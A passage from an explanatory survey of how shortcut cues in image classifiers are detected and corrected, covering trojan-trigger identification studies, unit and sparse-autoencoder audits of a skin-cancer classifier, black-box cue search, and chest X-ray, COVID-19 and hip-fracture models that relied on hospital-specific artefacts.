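Like the clustering of heatmaps for the horse photographs, this lets a person inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. The third path is the most informative because it contains cats and dogs in equal numbers once the patch colour stops helping. A person who looked through the first two groups would probably notice the patches. But Kroeger and Bindschaedler knew about the patches when they sorted the results by colour, and none of their six research questions tests whether someone who had not been told about them would find them. Heatmaps and a search for similar training pictures also pointed to the patches, so this cue was easy to find.

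Kroeger and Bindschaedler also found a possible cue that they had not planted. In a network that classifies hair colour, one path for "blond" consisted mostly of women against warm, earth-coloured backgrounds. It included several brown-haired people whom the network had labelled blond. They suspect that background colour and gender outweighed hair colour. Changing the background would be one way to check.

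### Naming a trigger from synthesised pictures

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested people who had not seen the planted cues. The researchers further trained an ImageNet network on pictures, a few of them altered or relabelled, so that it learned twelve trojans, which are faults that each link a trigger to a wrong label.

| Kind of trigger | Example | Success rates of the four triggers |
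|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | a smiley makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| Style of the whole picture | elephant skin makes any picture "ice cream" | 82.0% to 100% |
| Ordinary object in the scene | a fork makes any picture a "cicada" | 30.8% to 42.8% |

The team altered only one picture in 3,000 for each patch or style, and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each object. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points, but an engineer without the original network to compare against would have little reason to suspect anything.

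They first tested 16 heatmap methods on pictures that contained the patches, which gave the methods an advantage, and compared each heatmap with the patch's true position. Most methods had trouble beating a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how the score changes, beat the edge detector consistently.

Feature synthesis starts from a label, such as "cicada", and constructs pictures that the network assigns to that label, so it doesn't require any pictures containing the trigger. The best earlier method adjusts the internal activity of an image generator until it produces patches that cause the classifier to mislabel other pictures when pasted into them. Casper and colleagues added a version that retrains the generator, and another that searches a collection of real pictures for patches that have a similar effect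 on the network.

They then surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from one method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method brought the average above 50% correct. The group that saw all nine sets of pictures did best, though not by a statistically significant margin, and no method worked for style triggers.

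The task was easier than an engineer's. Participants knew there was a trigger and only had to recognise it in a list. Networks also tend to learn trojans very strongly, and Casper and colleagues say finding them may be much easier than debugging a real model.

In a follow-up competition, teams had no list of options to choose from. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that five teams tried to name four secret triggers using any method they liked. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two teams found all four, two found three and one found only the spoon.

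One of the two successful teams used an improved picture generator, which also set a new record on the multiple-choice test. The other used TextCAVs, which makes a concept vector from a word instead of a set of pictures. A linear layer translates CLIP's representation of the word into the activity of the network under test. The team ran a long list of words through it and kept those to which the faulty network was much more sensitive than an ordinary ImageNet network was. With this method, nobody has to guess the cue in advance, but the cue must be on the list and a sound network must be available for comparison.

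The contestants still knew more than most engineers would. They knew that each trigger was an ordinary object and which wrong label it produced. Style triggers remained hard to find.

### Recent studies give people more help

Several newer methods let people judge a possible cue without having to think of it first. One shows them a counterfactual, a copy of a picture with just enough changed to switch the classifier's answer. If the change has nothing to do with the class, the classifier may be using a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends changing one property at a time and making several different counterfactuals for each picture so that together they cover all the cues the classifier uses.

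In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person sees such pairs and decides whether to use each altered picture in further training. In a control condition, these decisions are random, which separates the benefit of the person's judgement from that of having more pictures. Most experiments use a second network instead of a person.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants mark misleading concepts in models that base their answers on concepts people can understand. Their instructions describe a classifier that recognises wolves by snow and ask them to find similar faults, which makes them comparable to the warned group in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. The researchers also added some likely misleading concepts to the list for one of the two models.

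*DEXTER* (2025) combines synthesised pictures with written explanations. For the class "dog sled", none of the classifier's five most important features included a sled. In its user study, 100 crowd workers judged how well the synthesised pictures matched what the classifier attended to. A good match would make the pictures more trustworthy, but it would not show that people can notice unprompted that the sled is missing.

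The studies in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) measure how well people understand a classifier by asking them to predict its answers. Participants first see pictures and the classifier's answers, with or without explanations. One task uses leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape, so participants have to learn from details such as the veins. Uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's answers than having no explanation.

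## Checking a skin-cancer classifier unit by unit

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for searching individual units by words, much as one SaTML team searched a whole network for hidden triggers. A person types a phrase such as "ruler", and SemanticLens finds the units that match it. The team's institute, Fraunhofer HHI in Berlin, offers an online demonstration.

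The team used it to audit a classifier that labels magnified photographs of skin as either "melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer, or "other". The classifier is a VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers, and the audit covers the 512 units just before its output.

### Making units searchable

1. For each unit, collect the 20 test pictures that make it most active.
2. Crop each picture to the part that made the unit active. The team used concept relevance propagation (CRP), which extends the method behind the horse heatmaps to individual units, and cut away everything with less than 1% of the highest relevance.
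3. Run the crops through an image-text model such as CLIP and average the results. The average ϑ is the unit's description.
4. Run a phrase through the same model and compute its cosine similarity to ϑ, *s*(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖). This is 1 if the two point the same way.
5. Subtract the similarity between ϑ and an empty phrase, because most pictures resemble any phrase a little.

Suppose a unit's similarity is 0.30 to "ruler", 0.22 to "ragged border" and 0.25 to the empty phrase. Subtracting the empty phrase's similarity from the other two gives scores of 0.05 for "ruler" and −0.03 for "ragged border", so the unit probably responds to rulers.

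For an audit, the engineer writes one list of valid phrases and one of spurious phrases, and records each unit's best score on each list. A unit is suspect if its best score on the spurious list is positive. If both scores are negative, a person has to look at the unit's pictures, since it may respond to something nobody listed. Tests limited to concepts an engineer names don't flag such units, and they left the tag on the hand X-rays undetected.

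The descriptions depend on the image-text model. An ordinary CLIP may have learned little about skin lesions, so the team used a version trained on pictures of them. CLIP can also have its own shortcuts, as the garbage trucks with a logo showed.

### Comparing units with the ABCDE rule

Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule. Dreyer and colleagues turned each letter into search phrases, including these:

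| Letter | Warning sign | Search phrases |
|---|---|---|
| A | Asymmetry | asymmetric lesion, irregular pigment network |
| B | Border | ragged border, notched border |
| C | Colour | blue-white veil, multicolored |
| D | Diameter | large lesion, larger than 6mm |
| E | Evolving (changing over time) | bleeding, crusty surface |

Some of these signs are hard to judge from a single photograph. A single photograph cannot show change over time, so crusts and bleeding have to serve as indirect signs of it, and a lesion's size in millimetres can be determined only if the scale is known. A match with "larger than 6mm" is therefore weak evidence that the network measures size.

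The team also listed signs of harmless lesions, such as a smooth border, and spurious cues that earlier studies had reported: hairs, plasters, reddened skin, rulers, dark corners and ink marks.

The search found units for several valid signs, including the blue-white veil and irregular streaks. It also found units that respond to measurement scales (unit 403), blue plasters (unit 508), and red skin (unit 272).

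The team used CRP to measure how much each of these units contributed to the score for "melanoma" or "other". They took each unit's highest share of the score across the test pictures, so a unit could rank high even if it mattered in only a few of them. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to "other". Scales contributed to both answers, slightly more to "melanoma".

The test set had no pictures of melanoma with red skin or a plaster, so ordinary test accuracy could not measure how the classifier would handle such cases. Examining the units gave the team a reason to test them.

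### Removing forty units

Dreyer and colleagues tried two corrections. In one, they pruned (permanently switched off) the 40 units whose labels matched spurious cues. In the other, they changed the training data and retrained the network. They used the pictures that activated the suspect units to find and remove affected training data, then pasted plasters and other artefacts onto random training pictures so that the artefacts no longer predicted the label.

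Both corrections raised accuracy on pictures without artefacts, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. The gain was small, and accuracy on such pictures does not show whether the classifier relies on the cues. To test this, the team copied rulers and plasters onto clean test pictures, and imitated red skin by mixing 30% of a pinkish red into every pixel.

The pruned network remained highly sensitive to these changes. Under the red tint, its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts.

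Pruning may have failed because many units each carry a little information about the same cue. Suppose red skin changes a score by 10, of which 4 comes through the pruned units and 0.05 through each of 120 others. Pruning then leaves 6 of the 10, although none of the remaining units looks important. Evidence was spread this widely in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, where no unit contributed more than 8.0% to the score for "ox" in any test picture. In a ResNet-50, one unit contributed up to 60.8%.

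The red tint result is also odd. If red skin counts towards "other", adding red should produce more "other" answers, yet accuracy on those lesions fell. The tint covers the lesion as well as the surrounding skin, so it may have changed colours that the network uses to recognise melanoma. If so, the test measures more than reliance on red skin.

### Oxen under palm trees

SemanticLens reported more convincing evidence of shortcut cues in two ImageNet classifiers. The ResNet-50 had units for carts, palm trees and Indian people that contributed to the label "ox", probably because many ImageNet photos of oxen show them working on farms. The VGG-16 also used carts and savanna, but apparently not palm trees.

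Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures of these cues without an ox and compared the ResNet-50's "ox" scores for them with its scores for real oxen. When a picture contained only one cue, the real ox scored higher in more than 98% of comparisons. When the pictures showed a person pulling a cart under palm trees, this fell to 91%, and the network ranked "ox" among its top five labels for over half of them. When palm trees replaced savanna, the ResNet-50 responded much more than the VGG-16 did, as expected from their units.

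The team extended the audit to 26 more ImageNet classes and reported that all of them used spurious or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel". That conclusion depends on which concepts are listed as valid. The list for "red fox" includes "running through snow", so an engineer with stricter lists would have found more suspect units.

### When one unit responds to several things

Some units in the skin-lesion network that Le and colleagues studied responded to both a coloured patch and the lesion. Networks can have many such units because they can represent a property as a direction in a layer's activity, spread over several units. This lets them represent more properties than they have units.

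Suppose a layer has two units. A plaster adds 2 to the first and 1 to the second, and a ragged border adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second, so a picture with both gives (3, 3). Switching off the first unit leaves (0, 3), which removes part of each cue. The same (3, 3) can be written as 1 × (2, 1) + 1 × (1, 2), where the first term is the plaster's contribution and the second is the border's. Setting the first coefficient to 0 removes the plaster's contribution and leaves all of the border's, (1, 2).

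A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without being told what they should mean. It turns the activity *x* of a layer into a longer list *z* and then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

*z* = max(0, *W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

Each entry of *z* is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of *W*_dec is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b* to make this loss small:

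*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activity. The second pushes most features to zero, so that each *x* becomes a sum of a few directions. A larger λ gives fewer active features but usually a less accurate copy. The loss has no term for plasters or borders, so a feature need not match anything a person would name.

To test whether the classifier relies on a feature, an engineer can switch it off:

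1. Run a picture up to the chosen layer and compute *z*.
2. Rebuild the activity from *z*, run the remaining layers and record the score.
3. Set the feature's entry in *z* to 0, rebuild the activity and run the remaining layers again.
4. Subtract the second score from the first.
5. Repeat with a randomly chosen feature for comparison.

Step 2 matters because the copy is never perfect. Comparing with the untouched network would mix the effect of the feature with errors in the copy.

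### Muting many features at once

Ahsan and colleagues tested this as a remedy on Waterbirds and on skin photographs. Half of the benign lesions in their collection had a coloured bandage, compared with 0.5% of the malignant ones.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activity just before its last layer. Using a few pictures labelled for whether the shortcut was present, they computed how strongly each autoencoder feature correlated with the shortcut. They then set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero, rebuilt the activity from the remaining features, and passed it to the original last layer.

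The table gives worst-group accuracy with only 25 labelled pictures available per group. The comparison methods are last-layer retraining and training on groups cut to the same size.

| | No correction | Last layer retrained | Equal groups | Features muted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 27.7% | 74.9% |
| Skin, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 45.2% | 52.8% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 59.0% | 83.3% |
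| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 53.1% | 41.2% |

The ResNet-50's average over the four groups of skin lesions also rose, from 71.6% to 83.0%, so its gain is not just a shift towards answering "malignant". Muting worked almost as well when the labelled pictures were all benign (74.3% on the worst group). This is useful in medicine, where malignant lesions with a bandage may be too rare to collect.

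Muting's advantage depends on having few labels. With 200 pictures per group, last-layer retraining nearly matched muting on both ResNet-50 networks, and the two competing methods beat muting on both AlexNets. Ranking features probably needs fewer examples than fitting new weights does.

Ahsan and colleagues also varied the share of muted features. Accuracy rose quickly and then stayed level until they had muted more than 70%. An engineer doesn't need to choose the percentage carefully, but the result raises doubts about how specific the muted features are. The researchers did not test muting an equal number of random features, which would show how much of the gain comes from picking the right ones.

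### Switching off one feature in an aircraft classifier

Muting a set of features at once can correct a classifier without showing what any one of them does. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tested single features in a network that sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy.

The network's last feature maps form a 7 by 7 grid with 768 numbers at each position. Sharma's autoencoder converted these into 8,192 features and preserved 99.78% of the variance. He then looked at the image patches that most activated the strongest features, and picked eight features that seemed to match parts of an aircraft, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

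The labels were only approximate. The top 50 patches for one landing-gear feature all came from Boeing 737s, but some showed the engine.

For each feature, Sharma took the 50 patches that activated it most. He switched the feature off, and in a separate test he blurred the part of the photograph that had activated it. The table gives the average drop in the correct label's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) and how often the network's prediction changed.

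| Change | Fall in score | Same change at random | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature off at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Feature off everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% |
| One patch blurred | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% |
| 3 by 3 patches blurred | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% |

The features responded to parts of the picture that mattered, but the network barely relied on any one feature. Switching off a feature that responds to landing gear shows that it does not explain the answer. An engineer who saw only that the feature responded to landing gear, and that the score collapsed when the landing gear was blurred, could easily conclude that it did.

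The figure of 0.007 understates a feature's importance because the network averages the 49 positions before it computes its scores, which divides the effect of a change at one position by 49. The fall of 0.098 is a fairer measure, though it is still small.

Blurring nine patches also removes more than one cue, because it blurs everything in 18% of the picture. The blur itself may disrupt the network too, since blurring a random area of that size lowered the score by 1.074. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over several features and positions. If so, switching features off one at a time understates their combined effect. He tested only eight hand-picked features from one autoencoder, so others may matter more.

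### Training the autoencoder again

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, so training it again from another random seed produces different features. If an engineer finds a "bandage" feature, it may reflect how that autoencoder was trained more than what the classifier has learned.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its counterpart from a second autoencoder. He used two general image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. (SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from pictures with text.) For each setting he trained five autoencoders on the same layer and paired their features so that the directions agreed as closely as possible. He then removed each feature and its partner separately and compared how the model's output changed:

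ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the change from removing the first feature, δ′ is the change from removing its partner, and the sums run over a set of test images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which is the value ε takes when the partner has the same kind of effect at half the strength.

| Model and layer | Features | Active at a time | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) |
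| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) |

The passes are not due to chance. When Li paired features with autoencoders whose directions had stayed random, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.

The size of the autoencoder seems to matter a good deal. In an earlier trial on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, only 1,038 pairs passed, compared with 1,790 for half as many features. The engineer chooses the number of features, so stability depends partly on how the autoencoder is set up.

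Features with similar directions can also fail the test, because they can add the same direction to different parts of a picture. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 closest matches failed. Li also tried replacing the partner with a weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's features, but this raised the number of passes only from 1,790 to 1,852 in the last row of the table. Most failures therefore do not come from one feature splitting into several.

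Comparing what the two features add at the layer itself predicts most outcomes without running the rest of the model. This check was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. An engineer could use it to screen features before naming them.

Li did not test classifiers with a known shortcut, and a correction can be stable even when the features are not. Ahsan and colleagues ran their experiments with three random seeds, training new autoencoders each time, and the standard deviation of the muting results in their table never exceeded 1.3 percentage points. Different autoencoders may divide up the bandage differently and still let an engineer remove most of it.

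### Following a cue from layer to layer

*Representation Is Not Reliance* (ICML 2026) starts with a network trained on a shortcut and uses automated concept discovery to find patterns that might encode the shortcut. It traces each pattern through the layers and checks whether the pattern still predicts the label once the shortcut no longer does. The patterns predicted the label on the biased images but stopped predicting it when the distribution changed.

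The paper then reports the same patterns in a network trained without the shortcut, still clearly separable and in consistent places in the picture. When the test pictures again linked the cue to the label, the patterns predicted the label even in this network. A feature can therefore track the label closely without showing that the network learned a shortcut, because the correlation may exist only in the pictures. The same caution applies to any method that picks features by correlation.

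Weakening the candidate patterns changed how much the predictions depended on them, which is direct evidence that the classifier relies on them. Most patterns remained traceable until the last stage, where the network pools its activity and discards information about position. SemanticLens and Ahsan's autoencoders both analyze the end of the network, so an engineer who wants to locate a cue in the image may do better with an earlier layer.

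Finding no unit for rulers in one layer does not rule out that the skin-cancer classifier relies on them. According to *Inference Dynamics*, a cue can affect the output from a layer where a simple classifier cannot yet detect it easily.

### Searching without access to the inside

Companies often sell access to a classifier without revealing its weights, so customers see only the probability of each label. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for cues under this restriction, using an image generator and a language model.

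1. Start with a short description of a scene and have the generator draw it.
2. Give the picture to the classifier and record the probability *s* of the chosen label.
3. Subtract a running average of earlier probabilities from *s* to see whether the description is improving, and compare *s* with a high target to decide how large the next change should be.
4. Put both results into words. One copy of the language model suggests an edit, and another rewrites the description in at most 20 words.
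5. Repeat, keeping the best descriptions and the words that occur in them.

If the running average is 0.30, the new probability 0.50 and the target 0.90, the trend is +0.20 and the remaining distance is 0.40. This feedback means the language model is moving in the right direction but still needs to make a substantial change.

The method produces a ranked list of words for each label. If the list for "waterbird" were full of words like "lake" and "wave", an engineer would have good reason to test the classifier on pictures of birds on land. Carnemolla and colleagues tried the method on ImageNet, Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, and report that it performs almost as well as methods that use a network's weights or training data.

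These words are still only suggestions. A high score shows that a picture's contents together are enough for the label, but the generator may have drawn things the description did not mention. Including a lake in the description could also have raised the score only because the generator draws better ducks on water. To separate these explanations, the engineer has to change the background without changing the bird.

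### What each method requires

| | Access to the network | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | Activity of the units, and weights to compute relevance | Example pictures, an image-text model that knows the subject, lists of phrases |
| Muting autoencoder features | Activity of one layer, which the engineer must be able to replace | Pictures to train the autoencoder, some of them labelled for the cue |
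| Tracing concepts through layers | Activity of many layers | Pictures in which the shortcut no longer works, and a network trained without it for the comparison |
| UNBOX | Output probabilities only | A generator that can draw the subject, and a language model |

Muting requires an engineer to know the cue already, so it is suited to use after an audit. SemanticLens and UNBOX can help an engineer find a cue, although with SemanticLens somebody must either put the cue on a list or recognise it in the pictures of an unlabelled unit.

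UNBOX would need convincing pictures of skin lesions to test a melanoma classifier that a hospital has bought from a company, though it otherwise seems well suited to the task. Dreyer and colleagues had no suitable generator for such pictures, so they pasted rulers and plasters onto real photographs. Once the hospital knew which objects to paste, it could run the same test without access to the network's internals.

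## Chest X-ray classifiers that fail at other hospitals

Pasting a ruler onto a skin photograph shows how a classifier reacts to rulers, but not how much worse it will perform at another clinic. Researchers have measured this drop in performance for chest X-rays by training a network on one hospital's images and testing it on another's. They could do this because several hospital systems have released large collections of these X-rays.

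These studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. When a disease is rare, a classifier can get high accuracy by calling everyone healthy, but its AUC is still 0.5.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

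*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff take to patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The Mount Sinai labels also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

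The table gives the AUC of three networks on X-rays they had not seen in training.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the mixed test set, but on either hospital's X-rays alone it did about as well as the network trained only there. The mixture makes the task easier because the hospital itself predicts pneumonia. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Let *a* be the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai and *b* the share of the other X-rays that do. Counting ties as half, the rule has

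AUC = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2.

From the pneumonia rates above, *a* is about 0.92 and *b* about 0.20 in the mixed test set, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

They also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The strongest evidence was in the corners, where technicians place a metal token that marks the patient's left or right side. But removing the token would not have hidden the hospital. When the team divided the network's last feature maps into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough on its own to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty.

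This network learned to recognise hospitals, which shows that the cue is available but not that a pneumonia classifier relies on it. To test whether one does, Zech and colleagues put together five collections, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every collection, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals differed.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
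|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on X-rays from those hospitals. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the training hospitals and the more its performance dropped in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so differences within the last column are uncertain, but the gap between the two AUC columns is large in every unbalanced collection.

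Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

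### COVID-19 classifiers trained on two sources

In 2020, many teams built COVID-19 classifiers using X-rays of patients with the disease from one source and X-rays of patients without it from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to find out what such networks learn.

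Their first collection combined 112,120 X-rays from the NIH with 408 from GitHub that had been gathered from scientific publications and websites. PubMedCLIP's false alarms on COVID-19, described earlier, involved the same two sources. The second collection seemed safer because all its X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 96,270 X-rays without COVID-19 from one hospital and 1,596 of COVID-19 patients from several hospitals.

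DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new X-rays from their own collections, but 0.76 and 0.70 on each other's. The Valencia collection therefore contained shortcuts too, which the team had not expected.

Simpler networks lost just as much performance, so network size was probably not the cause. The team also tested whether the loss arose because the GitHub images showed more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, which were labeled from laboratory tests. The loss remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

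### Markers, borders and shoulders

DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps with expected gradients, which extends the integrated gradients used in the hand X-ray study. It compares an X-ray *x* with training X-rays *x*′ of patients without COVID-19 and gives pixel *i* the value

φᵢ = E[(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ],

where *f* is the network's score, α is a random number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over *x*′ and α. If the score simply adds up pixels with fixed weights, each pixel's value is its weight times its difference from the average comparison picture. A marker pixel with weight 5 and brightness 1, where the average is 0.2, gets 5 × 0.8 = 4.

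The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the left and right markers. In some X-rays they mainly highlighted the bottom corners or the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to look for COVID-19.

The team then trained a pair of image generators, called a CycleGAN, to make COVID-negative X-rays look COVID-positive, and the reverse. Each generator is trained against another network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. Training also penalizes differences between an original X-ray and the result of passing it through both generators in turn, which discourages unnecessary changes.

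To add signs of COVID-19, the generators made the lungs more opaque, which is medically sensible. They also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. Together, these changes reliably switched the classifiers' labels. But the generators learn how the two groups of X-rays differ, and a classifier may not rely on every difference.

Editing one thing at a time gives more direct evidence. The table shows the network's log odds of COVID-19, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability it assigns to the disease.

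| Edit to a single X-ray | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Marker from a positive X-ray put on a negative one | −13.86 | −0.01 |
| Marker from a negative X-ray put on a positive one | 10.00 | 4.37 |
| Shoulders of a negative X-ray moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 |

The first edit raised the probability from about one in a million to almost 50%. The second lowered it only from above 99.99% to about 99%, so this X-ray contained plenty of other evidence for the positive label. As a control, the team randomly swapped patches of the same size 1,000 times. The reported significance level of 0.005 for the first edit means that four of these swaps raised the score more than the marker did. The markers clearly affected the network, but these results are for individual images and don't show the average effect.

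### How large a drop should the cue predict?

A network that only recognised the source of each X-ray would have an AUC of 0.5 on the other collection if its cues had no connection with COVID-19 there. For the network with an AUC of 0.992, that would be a drop of 0.492. Its AUC actually fell by 0.232, to 0.76, which is 47% of that drop. The other network's AUC fell by 0.295, which is 60% of the 0.495 drop expected under the same assumptions. DeGrave and colleagues describe the loss as half of the predictive performance.

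Shortcuts may explain some of the remaining performance, because a shortcut can work in both collections. In both, COVID-19 patients' shoulders tended to be higher in the picture. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, which would help wherever more men than women had the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much each cue contributed in the second collection.

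A more specific forecast requires data on how often the cue occurs in each class at both places. In the Valencia collection, for example, the X-ray beam passed from front to back in 58.1% of the COVID-19 X-rays and 4.7% of the others. By the formula for the hospital rule, a classifier that used only beam direction would have an AUC of ½ + (0.581 − 0.047)/2 = 0.77 there. In the other collection, 26% of the GitHub X-rays and 40% of the NIH X-rays were taken this way, so the same classifier would score about 0.43, which is 0.34 lower and below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

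The same shortcut can therefore help at one new hospital and do harm at another. Heatmaps can't provide these percentages, so someone has to count how often the cue appears in the new hospital's X-rays, or at least know how its staff take the images.

### A hip-fracture model tested on matched patients

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found a similar weakness without using a second hospital. They had 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of them with a fracture, and records on the patients and how the hospital had handled them. Networks could predict all 19 recorded variables they tested from the X-ray alone, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority.

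To test whether the fracture network relied on such information, the team built test sets in which that information no longer helped predict fractures. Suppose one scanner took 60% of the X-rays with fractures and 20% of those without. A rule that used only the scanner would have an AUC of 0.7. If the researchers select the X-rays without fractures so that 60% of them also come from this scanner, the rule's AUC falls to 0.5.

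| Test set | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched by age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched by all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched by patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The network did no better than guessing on the fully matched test set. But another team's earlier hip-fracture network had an AUC of 0.99 with and without matching, although Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match for that network.

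Their study also shows why such a network may be less useful to doctors than its AUC suggests. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the X-ray did not improve this. A doctor who knows that a patient had an urgent order may count that evidence twice when the network gives a high score, not realising that the score partly reflects the order.

### Chest drains that give away a treated patient

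Some shortcuts come from medical practice and so occur at most hospitals. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which doctors often remove with a tube called a chest drain. Many of the NIH X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain because the patient was already being treated. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the drain, which is much easier to see than the trapped air, and then miss the condition in untreated patients in an emergency department.

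An ordinary test could hide this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, and the network finds all of them but only 6 of the 20 without one. It finds 86% overall, but it would find only 30% in an emergency department where nobody has had a drain yet. At a second hospital where 80% of the patients also have drains, it would again find 86%, so that test would seem to confirm that the network works. Unlike the hospital tags that Adebayo and colleagues planted, a drain means the same thing at every hospital. Reporting results separately for patients without a drain would expose the fault.

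### Looking for a cue with no obvious place

People can recognise a drain or a metal marker on a heatmap, but they may not recognise whatever reveals a patient's sex, especially in brain scans, where clinicians cannot reliably see it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, present OSCAR, a method for such cues that compares the heatmaps of three networks.

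In the chest X-ray experiment, the network under test learned to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The researchers made effusion correlate with sex in the training data, using 4,975 X-rays of women with an effusion and 4,975 of men without one, but only 25 of women without one and 25 of men with one.

1. Train two more networks on X-rays without this link, one to detect effusion and one to predict sex.
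2. Make a heatmap from each network for every test X-ray and divide it into regions.
3. Rank the regions of each heatmap by importance, and take each region's median rank over all the X-rays.
4. Compute how closely the tested network's ranking agrees with the sex network's, after removing the agreement that both have with the balanced effusion network.

Step 4 uses a partial correlation,

ρ = (*r*_TS − *r*_TB *r*_SB) / √((1 − *r*_TB²)(1 − *r*_SB²)),

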